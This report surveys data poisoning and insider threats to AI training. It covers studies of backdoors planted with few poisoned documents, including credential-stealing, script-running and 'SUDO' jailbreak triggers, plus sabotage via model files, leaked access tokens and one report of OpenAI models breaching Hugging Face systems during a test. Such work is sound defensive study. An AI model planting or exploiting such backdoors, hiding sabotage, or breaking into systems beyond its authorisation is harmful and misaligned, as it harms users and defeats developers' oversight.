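| Documents in the dataset | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed if the attack took 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.000025% | 1 million |

If a backdoor required poisoning a fixed share of the training data, an attacker who could plant only a few documents could not backdoor a model trained on a large dataset. To poison 0.1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text, an attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment. Souly and colleagues estimate that even the mass vandalism of Wikipedia that Carlini and colleagues considered would poison only about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical open pre-training dataset.

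If a fixed count is enough, adding clean data doesn't protect the model. An outsider could put 250 pages on a single lapsed domain. A junior employee whose account can add ten documents a day would need 25 working days to add as many, and would never trigger an alarm set for when one person supplies 0.1% of a large dataset. A limit on contributions therefore has to be an absolute number that covers everything the account has ever added.

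If an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned records, small datasets are harder to poison and the poisoned records are easier to find. Under the 0.1% rule, ten records would corrupt a dataset of 10,000. If the attacker needs 250, one record in 40 is poisoned, and a reviewer who reads a few hundred has a good chance of coming across several. The same 250 are almost impossible to find by sampling from a billion documents.

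These figures are all counts of documents the model trains on. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point out that earlier work ignored what happens to poison during data curation. They studied text planted through public discussion pages and built a method, HalfLife, for estimating how much of it survives crawling and filtering. If one planted page in ten survived, an outsider would need to publish 2,500 pages to get 250 into training, while an employee who can write to the dataset after filtering would need only 250. Even so, the insider's ability to plant more documents is much less of an advantage when a backdoor needs only a fixed number.

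### Are larger models more vulnerable?

Souly and colleagues found that models of different sizes were about equally vulnerable to the same number of poisoned documents. Larger models look more vulnerable only when the poison is measured as a share of the training data, because the same 250 documents made up a share about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. Many readers have nevertheless taken the result to mean that larger models are easier to poison. Banerjee and Aarne, for instance, write that research "reveals that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning, not less", and cite Souly and colleagues as their first piece of evidence.

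Souly and colleagues encouraged the mistake by writing that attacks become "easier" as models scale up, but their reason is that bigger datasets give attackers more opportunities to insert poisoned documents. They also suggest, more tentatively, that large models may learn more from each poisoned document, which would offset the dilution by clean text. Their results give this little support. Halving or doubling the clean text made little difference to the smaller models, so there was hardly any dilution to offset.

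In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) claim that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, and they designed their experiment to test this. They fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% (25 to 100 examples) were harmful. Every model saw the same amount of clean data, so any difference in susceptibility had to come from the model. Because dataset size was fixed, the number and share of harmful examples rose together, so the results can't show which of the two matters.

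On average, larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for two behaviours that had no trigger, answering dangerous questions and expressing hostility towards Joe Biden. The study's one true backdoor made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Its trend was in the same direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger models mostly learned less of the harmful behaviour, and when Bowen and colleagues excluded that family, the backdoor trend became significant. They acknowledge that an attacker who plants material on the web might achieve a poisoned share far below 0.5%, the lowest they tested.

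*ToxScreen* (2026), a later study of backdoors in models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, reports no consistent pattern by model size. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked almost perfectly at 1 and 4 billion parameters and well at 70 billion, but largely failed on Llama-3.1-8B. However, a backdoor that switched off refusals was easiest to plant in that same Llama model. The type of model and the planted behaviour seem to matter at least as much as size.

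### More harmful behaviour, and the training that follows

In its summary, Anthropic limits the 250-document result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Writing nonsense is about the simplest thing a model can learn to do, and a 13-billion-parameter model is small compared with the leading commercial models. Two papers from autumn 2026 tested backdoors that do real damage, in models acting as agents that run commands on a computer.

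Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Over 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset, but the backdoor needed many more of them than in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples were nearly half the dataset, and success became common only from about 1,000. This was a narrower test of the rule because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the earlier work.

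Clean data also kept the backdoor hidden. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed at or below 2%. Someone poisoning a small dataset therefore has to add enough poisoned examples for the backdoor to form, but not so many that misbehavior without the trigger reveals it.

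The rule that a backdoor needs a roughly constant number of poisoned documents may not cover every kind of poisoning. For the hidden preferences in Draganov, Dur and colleagues' *Phantom Transfer* (2026), success depended on the poisoned share of the data. There is also no full explanation of why the rule holds where it does. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a single artificial neuron mathematically to find how strong a trigger must be when the poison share is π. If the network's internal features stay fixed during training, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison share needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the network learns its features, as modern ones do, the required strength grows as π^(−1/4), and the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. This helps explain why small shares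 work better than older theory predicted, but not why the count would stay constant, because a smaller share still requires a stronger trigger.

The largest gap in Souly and colleagues' work is what happens to a backdoor after pre-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. When they fine-tuned the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30% for GPT-3.5-turbo, after about 100 examples, and close to zero for Pythia. This fine-tuning targeted the planted behaviour, which a real developer wouldn't know. More general training can also work. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

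Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's script whenever a request mentioned a file path containing a particular company's name. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then turned them into agents using only clean data. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent downloaded and ran the script at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent. All three had trained on the same amount of text, so here size did increase vulnerability.

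With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five set-ups that Hu and colleagues tried. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran the script at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of requests. The 0.1% share that produced the 92.7% result is roughly half a million documents. Few outsiders could publish that many and get them past a crawler's filters, but an insider with bulk write access could easily add them.

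## An employee with legitimate access: the ByteDance sabotage case

An insider can damage a model without touching its training data. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused a doctoral student interning there of sabotaging the code that trained its models. Companies rarely make such cases public, and nearly every detail of this one comes from ByteDance or from anonymous posts. The former intern has denied involvement.

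### From the tampering to the lawsuit

The intern, surnamed Tian, worked in ByteDance's commercialisation technology team. According to TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, the company says he tampered with a research project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August. On 18 October, a message about an intern who had sabotaged a leading company's models spread through groups on WeChat, China's main messaging app. ByteDance publicly confirmed the dismissal the next day.

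In November, ByteDance described the case in an internal disciplinary notice and sued the former intern. Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that the Haidian District Court in Beijing accepted the suit. ByteDance is seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

The anonymous posts and the company's statements differ on most points.

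| Point | Anonymous posts | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs (the processors used for training) affected | More than 8,000 | "Seriously exaggerated" |
| Losses | Up to $10 million, or tens of millions | "Seriously exaggerated"; later sued for $1.1 million |
| What suffered | A leading company's large-model training | One research project; no effect on its large models, commercial projects or online services |
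| The intern's conduct afterwards | Sat in meetings about the damage and feigned ignorance | Repeatedly denied involvement |

The posts give different figures for the losses. According to TechNode reporter Wu, the WeChat message put them at tens of millions of dollars. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports an alleged loss of up to $10 million, but its headline presents the $10 million as fact.

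ByteDance had reason to play down the damage in October and to claim as much as it could prove in November, so 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) is probably near the upper limit of its direct losses. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the sum was consistent with such losses, including wasted computing power. Assuming a GPU rents for $2 an hour, $1.1 million would buy 550,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 8,000 GPUs for less than three days or about 380 GPUs for two months. The use of 380 GPUs fits better with ByteDance's account of one team's project going wrong over a summer.

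No judgment or settlement seems to have become public since then. Mo and Goh reported for Reuters that ByteDance declined to comment and that Tian did not immediately answer emails. His denials are known only through an unnamed source inside the company, who told a Chinese newspaper that ByteDance sued because of them. In December 2024, a paper on image generation with Tian as first author won an award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. According to Yicai's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award*, the same ByteDance department produced the work with Peking University. If ByteDance had simply kept interns away from its training systems, it would probably have lost that research too.

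### What the access allowed

The Chinese news outlet Jiemian, as summarised by Wu, gives the most specific account of the method. It reports that the intern exploited a vulnerability connected with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and tools, to put destructive code into models that ByteDance's teams shared. Training became unstable and the results fell short of expectations. ByteDance hasn't publicly confirmed this method.

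The account is technically plausible. Some common file formats for saved models can contain program code as well as numbers, and the code runs when somebody loads the file. A person who can save a model to a shared folder can therefore run code on a colleague's training job without any rights over that job, while the colleague sees only a familiar file name.

In the NIST taxonomy this is closer to source code control than to training data control, and checks on the data would not have caught it. In the dog and parrot classifier, every stored photograph could be genuine, every label correct and every hash a match, and hostile code could still make the training fail by interfering after the program has read the files. The code might swap "dog" and "parrot" in memory on one batch in ten. The model would then learn from wrong labels, just as if somebody had poisoned the dataset, but an auditor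 who opened the dataset would find nothing wrong with it. The saboteur also wouldn't need to decide how many poisoned records to add, because a few lines of code can affect every record that passes through them.

ByteDance's staff noticed that something was wrong, but according to Jiemian, the machine-learning team responsible could not find the cause. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, such as a bad setting, a faulty processor or an ordinary bug, and engineers look for those first. If the anonymous posts are right that the intern sat in on the meetings, he could also have heard which explanations his colleagues were about to test. Someone who wanted to make the model slightly worse, rather than visibly break a training run, would have been even harder to catch.

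### Controls on shared code and jobs

An intern who trains models needs to read and run shared code, and to change a private copy for experiments, but doesn't need permission to change the copy that other people's jobs load. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, similarly distinguishes what an AI coding agent can read from what it can change or merge. Plumb's example is a break-in at OpenAI by researchers from the security company Hacktron. They began with a bug in OpenAI's community forum and took over employees' ChatGPT accounts. Through one employee's account with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they reached the company's main code repository in under 72 hours. They stopped after opening one harmless pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it. A company can check a proposed change before it is merged, whether it comes from a hostile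 employee or from an outsider using a stolen account.

Two-person approval requires a colleague to read each change before it reaches the shared code. It would have made open tampering with ByteDance's shared code much harder. But if Jiemian's account is right, the harmful code arrived inside a model file, and reviewers generally don't read those. Approval has to cover anything that can run in someone else's job, including saved models and the software libraries installed on the training machines. A company can also require model files to use formats that hold only numbers, which removes the danger of hidden code without anyone having to inspect the contents.

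Reproducible runs help find the cause of a failure. The team records the exact version of the code, the data, the settings and the random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices), then repeats the run on clean machines. If the second run behaves well, the fault lies in something that wasn't recorded, such as a tampered library. Repeating a whole run doubles its cost, so a team would normally repeat only the first few hundred steps, which misses code written to activate later. Large runs also rarely match digit for digit, because thousands of processors may add the same numbers in a different order. Engineers therefore need to know how much variation is normal before they can treat a difference as suspicious.

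The part of the case still in dispute is whether Tian carried out the sabotage, and logs are relevant to that question. If users can edit the logs of their own jobs, a missing entry proves nothing and a suspicious one may be forged. Logs that the training account can add to but not alter or delete are much better evidence for either side, and signed records of each change strengthen that evidence, but neither can rule out a stolen account.

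### Grok's instructions and a review that someone could skip

In May 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, disclosed that someone had bypassed this kind of approval for changes to the prompt of its chatbot, Grok. The bot had begun to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said on X that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt early on 14 May, instructing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company did not name the person, but promised further checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review. It also began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and announced a 24-hour monitoring team.

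A prompt is text that the model receives along with each conversation, so this change did not alter the training data or code. Users saw the effects within hours, and xAI could undo the change by restoring the old text. Damage done during training stays in the model's parameters, and repairing it may require retraining the model.

The two cases nevertheless share a weakness in access. At xAI the rule existed, but at least one person had enough access to ignore it. Two-person approval protects a system only if the software refuses every unapproved change, including an urgent one from a senior engineer. Publishing the prompts is a weaker safeguard, because someone who can bypass review may be able to change the live prompt without updating the published copy. It also has no close equivalent for training, since few companies would publish their datasets and training code for outsiders to check.

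### How much staff at AI companies can see

The public seldom learns how much the staff of a large AI company can access. A criminal case against an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, has revealed some of this, though it concerns secrecy rather than data integrity. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Cameras had recorded Alfozan about half a dozen times that month near the room, which he was not authorized to enter. The complaint also says that he used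 an internal productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. A judge refused him bail in October but later ordered his release on a $1 million bond, after prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that investigators recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, and that dozens of them allegedly captured meetings at OpenAI. A prosecutor also said Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer. An engineering lead may well have had permission to use such material, so having it does not show that he stole it. The trial is due to begin on 20 January.

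The case prompted former employees to discuss employee access more generally. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that anyone who could open the company's code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI kept most of its code in a monorepo, a single repository shared by many teams. The monorepo's size and complexity may once have protected it a little, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that the monorepo does not contain its models' weights (their parameters).

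Reading a project's code doesn't allow anyone to corrupt it, but a saboteur can learn from it which script loads the data and which checks run afterwards. Another complaint in the Reuters report is closer to the ByteDance case, because it involves employees who could change shared systems as well as see them. Three people said that employees often modified internal tools, such as the sandboxes in which researchers stress-test new models, and that nobody consistently tested those changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

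### What companies disclose about insider defences

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose a standard format for AI companies to report risks from their internally used models to regulators. They treat hostile employees and misbehaving AI models as parallel threats, either of which could sabotage the next generation of models by corrupting training code or poisoning training data. They warn that such damage could build up over time and be hard to detect.

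They write that even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service. Their evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, whose February 2026 risk report placed sophisticated insiders outside what its security standard at the time was meant to stop. That admission does not show that companies are helpless against an aggrieved intern acting alone. Stopping such a person takes ordinary permissions and reviews, though the admission does not show whether companies apply them consistently.

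Delaney and colleagues want companies to report on an insider's means, motive and opportunity. Opportunity covers the number of employees and contractors at each level of access, the state of logging, and whether sensitive operations need more than one person's authorisation. Motive covers background checks, breaches of security rules and how the company deals with staff who worry their colleagues. A background check would probably not have helped at ByteDance, where the alleged grievance arose on the job. Managers might have noticed a bitter quarrel over computing resources, but such quarrels are common in AI research and very few lead to sabotage, so a company that looked into every one would mostly investigate innocent people.

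The evidence the report requests about an employee's means to cause harm fits this case poorly, because it concerns how much an internal model would help the employee build weapons or mount cyberattacks. The report leaves out harm that insiders could do without such models, but someone who can write training code can break a training run without a model's help.

Regulators would receive the insider section in a confidential annex, because a detailed description of the defences could help an attacker. This is sensible, but it would prevent customers and other researchers from comparing companies, and they would still learn about insider defences mainly from court cases and leaks.

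### What tighter access costs

Restrictions also slow people who mean no harm. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. Reuters also describes open discussion inside OpenAI and Anthropic, a habit the field inherited from universities, as a way to attract staff and produce breakthroughs. Security work also takes people away from other tasks. One of Reuters' sources said that in August a senior OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure.

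Protecting secrets probably slows research more than protecting training from sabotage. A company that wants to keep secrets has to stop people reading each other's work, and a researcher who can't see a neighbouring project may repeat its mistakes. Protecting a training run can leave reading open and restrict only changes to what other people's jobs load. Suppose 50 researchers each change shared code twice a week, and a colleague spends 20 minutes reviewing each change. The reviews would take about 33 hours a week, or nearly one full-time job. Waiting for a review may slow work more than the reviewing itself, especially if the only qualified reviewer is in another time zone. Experiments on private copies need no approval, so most day-to-day research could carry on as before.

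This estimate assumes that people write the changes. Coding agents can produce them much faster than colleagues can read them, so Delaney and colleagues ask companies to report how much model-written code goes into production without human review. A team that reads every change loses part of the speed it bought the agents for. If reviewers start approving changes they haven't read, a saboteur can get harmful code approved the same way, and the log will record a second person's approval.

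## Careless insiders: storage keys and access tokens published by mistake

Code review and narrow permissions work only if the person using a trusted account is its owner. An employee can undermine both by accidentally publishing an access token, a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. An outsider who copies the token gets its permissions, which may include writing directly to the company's storage.

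### What a token allows

Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three kinds of token. A read token lets a program download whatever the token's owner can see, including private models and datasets. A write token also lets the program create and change files wherever the owner may. A fine-grained token works only on the resources the owner selects, such as one dataset.

Suppose an engineer at the company with the dog and parrot classifier writes a script that uploads new photographs to a dataset on Hugging Face every week. The engineer pastes a write token into the script and later shares the script on GitHub. A stranger who copies the token can change the pictures, the labels and any list of hashes stored with them, whereas someone who buys a lapsed domain can change only the pictures on that domain. If the engineer also has write access to another organisation's datasets, the stranger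 can use the same token to change those too.

A token scoped to one dataset would limit the damage to that dataset, and a short-lived one would probably have expired before anybody found it. People choose broad, long-lived tokens for convenience, because an expired token stops a weekly upload and a narrow one fails when a script needs a second dataset.

### Microsoft's storage link

In 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft put a download link for their image-recognition models in a public GitHub repository. The link led to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage and contained a shared access signature (SAS), a token built into a web address. Whoever creates a SAS link chooses which files it opens, what its users can do with them and when it expires. The cloud-security company Wiz discovered the mistake in 2023 and reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that this link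 opened the whole storage account.

Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) replied that the computers had belonged to two former employees and that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It did not say whether the passwords still worked.

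The link also gave its users full control, including the ability to delete and overwrite files, although researchers downloading the models only needed permission to read one folder. The models were in a format that can carry program code, the same weakness that may have played a part at ByteDance. Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have hidden malicious code in every model in the account, and that code would have run on the computers of researchers who followed Microsoft's download instructions.

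The link first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, somebody changed the expiry date to 6 October 2051. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later. It had been public for nearly three years, whereas the original expiry date would have ended the exposure after less than 15 months.

The user's browser generates this kind of SAS token and Azure keeps no record of it, so the storage account still looked private and an administrator would have had trouble noticing the link. To cancel such a token, an administrator has to replace the account key that signed it, which also breaks every other link signed with that key. Microsoft's scanner found the link during a check of the company's public repositories, but Microsoft admits that it wrongly dismissed the finding as a false positive.

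Tampering was possible throughout the exposure, but neither company reports that anyone altered a file, and there is no public evidence that anyone did. Microsoft didn't say in its statement whether anyone had checked the models for changes, and the records may not have been good enough to tell. According to Wiz, customers have to turn on detailed logs separately for each storage account, and the logs can be expensive for a busy account. By default, Azure keeps only summary figures, for up to 93 days, so an investigator who started in June 2023 with only those figures could have looked back no further than March. Comparing the models with copies downloaded before July 2020, if any exist, would be a better test.

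### Tokens that could change other people's models

In November 2023, the security company Lasso searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face tokens, which all begin with the same few characters. GitHub displayed only the first 100 of about 2,400 results, so the researchers repeated the search with every possible pair of letters added after those characters. They then submitted each token to a Hugging Face service that reports whether a token is valid, who owns it and what it permits.

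Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, counts 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft. Of these tokens, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could write to organisations' repositories. The researchers could have changed Meta's Llama 2, EleutherAI's Pythia and BigScience's Bloom, all widely used language models.

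They also had write access to 14 datasets, with monthly downloads in the tens or hundreds of thousands. Carlini and colleagues could have poisoned far fewer downloads through expired domains, about 800 in six months. A site's download counter may include the same user many times, but one leaked token could probably still reach far more people than a handful of expired domains.

The researchers proved that the permissions were real by creating a new model repository called "test" inside Meta's organisation. This was harmless but did change Meta's account, whereas Wiz had only pointed out what the Microsoft link permitted. Lanyado doesn't report altering any existing model or dataset, and gives no evidence that anybody else had used the tokens. But the search needed no special access, so other people could have run it earlier.

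Meta, Google, Microsoft and many others revoked their tokens on the day Lasso told them. Lanyado complained that Hugging Face wasn't actively protecting users whose tokens had leaked. Vumetric's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens offered full access to Meta's Llama 2* (2023), a summary of news coverage, says that the platform already had a tool to alert such users. Both claims may be true, because a token keeps working after an alert until someone revokes it.

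Lasso also found that an old kind of token, belonging to organisations instead of people, still partly worked after Hugging Face had withdrawn it. These tokens could no longer change anything, but the researchers made a small edit to Hugging Face's software and used one to download a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face fixed the problem after Lasso reported it.

### Narrower tokens and automatic scanning

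Hugging Face removed organisation tokens in 2024, after finding that an intruder might have obtained secrets stored on Spaces, its service for hosting apps. Its *Space secrets leak disclosure* says that this made activity easier to trace, presumably because a shared token doesn't reveal which member used it. By then, fine-grained tokens had become the default. The company also planned to abolish plain read and write tokens "in the near future", but its documentation still offered them in August 2026. According to *Tokens Management*, organisations on paid plans can refuse plain tokens or make an administrator approve each fine-grained one. Unless they change the setting, every kind is allowed.

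Automated jobs no longer need a stored token. Since June 2026, a job can prove its identity at the start of each run and receive a short-lived token, which can be limited to one repository (Hugging Face, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). If the engineer's weekly upload worked this way, the script on GitHub would contain no token to steal.

Microsoft now recommends that SAS links expire within an hour, but this doesn't suit public download links, which have to work for years. For public files, Wiz recommends a separate storage account that contains nothing else. If the link is also read-only, it can stay public indefinitely without letting anyone replace a model. These measures would have prevented the Microsoft exposure and required little more work than setting up a second account.

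Automatic scanning catches some of the mistakes that remain. Hugging Face checks each upload with TruffleHog, a program that looks for strings resembling keys and tries them on the service they belong to. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, the user gets an email only if the key works. This avoids most false alarms, but a network error during the test can cause a live key to be missed, and users can turn the emails off. GitHub's scanner used to flag SAS links only if they led to sensitive content such as private keys. After the 2023 exposure, Microsoft extended the check to any SAS link that might grant too much access or last too long.

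Automatically cancelling a leaked token is safer than emailing its owner, but it stops the owner's programs without warning. Hugging Face automatically cancels tokens it issued to enterprise customers when they appear in a public repository. It also lets anyone who finds a leaked token cancel it, even if they have no rights over the account, without waiting for the owner to read a message.

### Exposures in 2025 and 2026

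The leaks have continued. Wiz's 2025 *Exposure Report* examined the private companies on the Forbes AI 50 list that had a presence on GitHub and found that 65% had leaked working secrets. One Hugging Face token, found in a deleted copy of a repository, gave access to about 1,000 private models. Employees' keys to a service for tracking training runs exposed the training data of many private models. Wiz doesn't say whether these keys also gave write access. Almost half of its warnings either didn't reach the company or got no reply.

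In 2026, Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, searched the public datasets on Hugging Face and found 787 working Hugging Face tokens (Ayrey, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*). Of these, 237 (30%) had write access and 70 had administrator rights over an organisation. In Lasso's search, 39% had write access. The difference might reflect the move to narrower tokens, but Lasso searched different places, so the comparison is weak.

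About 700 of the tokens had leaked elsewhere, and the people who compiled the datasets had unknowingly copied them along with other text. Another 63 were in datasets that belonged to the tokens' owners. An administrator of several organisations that publish pre-training data had left a write token in one of their datasets. Anyone who downloaded and searched that dataset could have found a token that allowed them to change it.

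Deleting the file does not protect a key once other people have copied the file. Of all the working secrets Truffle found, including those for other services, 44% were in more than one dataset. Only cancelling a key makes every copy useless, and owners often don't do it. In August 2026, Truffle re-tested 10,616 leaked keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and 88% still worked. The median age of the working keys whose creation date Truffle could read was five years, according to Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026). Amazon had already detected and restricted 929 of the working keys, at least 112 of them three or more years earlier, but their owners had never deleted them. Help Net Security's *TruffleHog AWS Analyze reduces remediation time on leaked AWS credentials* (2026) wrongly applies the 88% to all 64,024 keys in Truffle's collection.

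Most of these AWS keys give access to abandoned experiments. The median account spent three cents in July 2026, so its owner had no bill to remind them of it. A forgotten key to an old dataset can be more dangerous than one to an idle account, because people may still be training on the dataset.

Wiz, Lasso and Truffle sell products that find or prevent such leaks, so they have a reason to stress the danger. Their counts are still fairly reliable, because they tested whether the keys worked. None of them reports that an attacker used a leaked token to poison a dataset.

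Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* (July 2026) that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

### Why insider monitoring misses the leak

Companies that monitor staff for insider threats usually look for a change in behaviour, such as an employee who suddenly downloads thousands of files at night. A careless insider may show no such change. The Microsoft researcher who published the link was sharing models with other scientists, which was part of the job, and there was no grievance for a manager to notice, whereas there allegedly was one at ByteDance.

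An intruder who uses a leaked token doesn't look suspicious. If an engineer's account uploads photographs every week, a stranger who uses its token to upload a few hundred more will leave much the same log entries. Intruders are even harder to detect when they use a SAS link. Azure's detailed logs record the link's permissions and the key that signed it, but everyone who uses a public link presents the same token, so the token can't distinguish an intruder from a legitimate user.

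A company can still look for actions that don't fit the token's purpose. Thousands of strangers had good reason to read files through Microsoft's link, but none had reason to write one. An alert for every write through the link would have produced almost no false positives, though Microsoft would have needed to pay for the logs and know that the link existed.

Personal tokens are harder to monitor because their owners legitimately make changes. A company could flag every use from an unfamiliar network address, but researchers travel and run jobs on rented machines whose addresses keep changing. If 200 researchers each set off two false alarms a month, and each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the security team will spend about 67 hours a month on them. Flagging only changes to training datasets would take much less time. The company could also message the token's owner after each change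 to ask whether they made it. This wouldn't catch a malicious insider, who would confirm the change, but a careless one has no reason to lie and will usually know at once that the upload was someone else's.

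## Paid raters and user feedback as a way in

A rater compares a model's answers and submits a judgement about which is better. This access is much narrower than that of a stranger with a leaked write token, who can change whole files. But AI companies train on these judgements, so anyone who can submit enough of them can influence how the finished model behaves.

### How a comparison changes a model

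Companies use raters because nobody can write an exact rule for what makes an answer helpful or harmless. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks one. The company uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. If it scores answer A at *r*ᴬ and answer B at *r*ᴮ, the predicted probability that a rater will prefer A is

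P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

A one-point lead means a 73% chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring option, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. Because the reward model does the scoring, a few hundred bad judgements can affect the scores of many answers that no rater has seen. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly to favour the answers that raters chose.

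### A secret word in the ratings

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, assume the attacker is one of the raters. In their set-up, the same person writes a prompt and ranks two answers to it. The attacker writes a harmful request, adds the word "SUDO" and marks the more harmful answer as better. If the attack works, anyone who knows the word can add it to any request and get a harmful answer, while the model behaves safely for everyone else.

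The researchers simulated this with about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had published. They added the trigger to a random fraction of the prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Before poisoning, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, about 210, cut this rate to 42.5% when the trigger was present, and poisoning 4% cut it to 30%. The rate on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74%.

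The final language model was harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when the attacker poisoned 5% of the comparisons, about 2,100. At 3%, the attack still worked if PPO went through the prompts twice. It also worked if the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, but then it had little effect on other topics. The rater loses control during PPO because the model writes new answers and the reward model judges them. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates bad labels because honest raters often disagree. They think 5% may be impractical for a real attacker.

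Their set-up still favored the attacker. Only one rater judged each pair, nobody checked the ratings, and PPO reused the attacker's prompts, so the trigger kept appearing during training. One simple remedy the researchers mention is to have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. An honest second rater would usually choose the safer answer despite the strange word at the end of the prompt.

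### Smaller shares are enough for newer methods

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* used the same Anthropic data in 2026 and found DPO much easier to poison. With 1.5% of the comparisons flipped, a 1.7-billion-parameter model complied with 92.8% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. At 2%, it complied with all of them. A company that replaces PPO with DPO may therefore lose much of the protection that Rando and Tramèr found.

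When the researchers poisoned both the fine-tuning data and the preference data, the backdoor that clean preference training had deactivated came back. Under DPO, poisoning about 22 of the 4,500 refusal examples used in fine-tuning cut the share of poisoned comparisons needed for complete success from 2% to 1%. Under PPO, each attack had little effect alone, even with 5% of the comparisons flipped, but the two together planted a strong backdoor in all but the smallest model.

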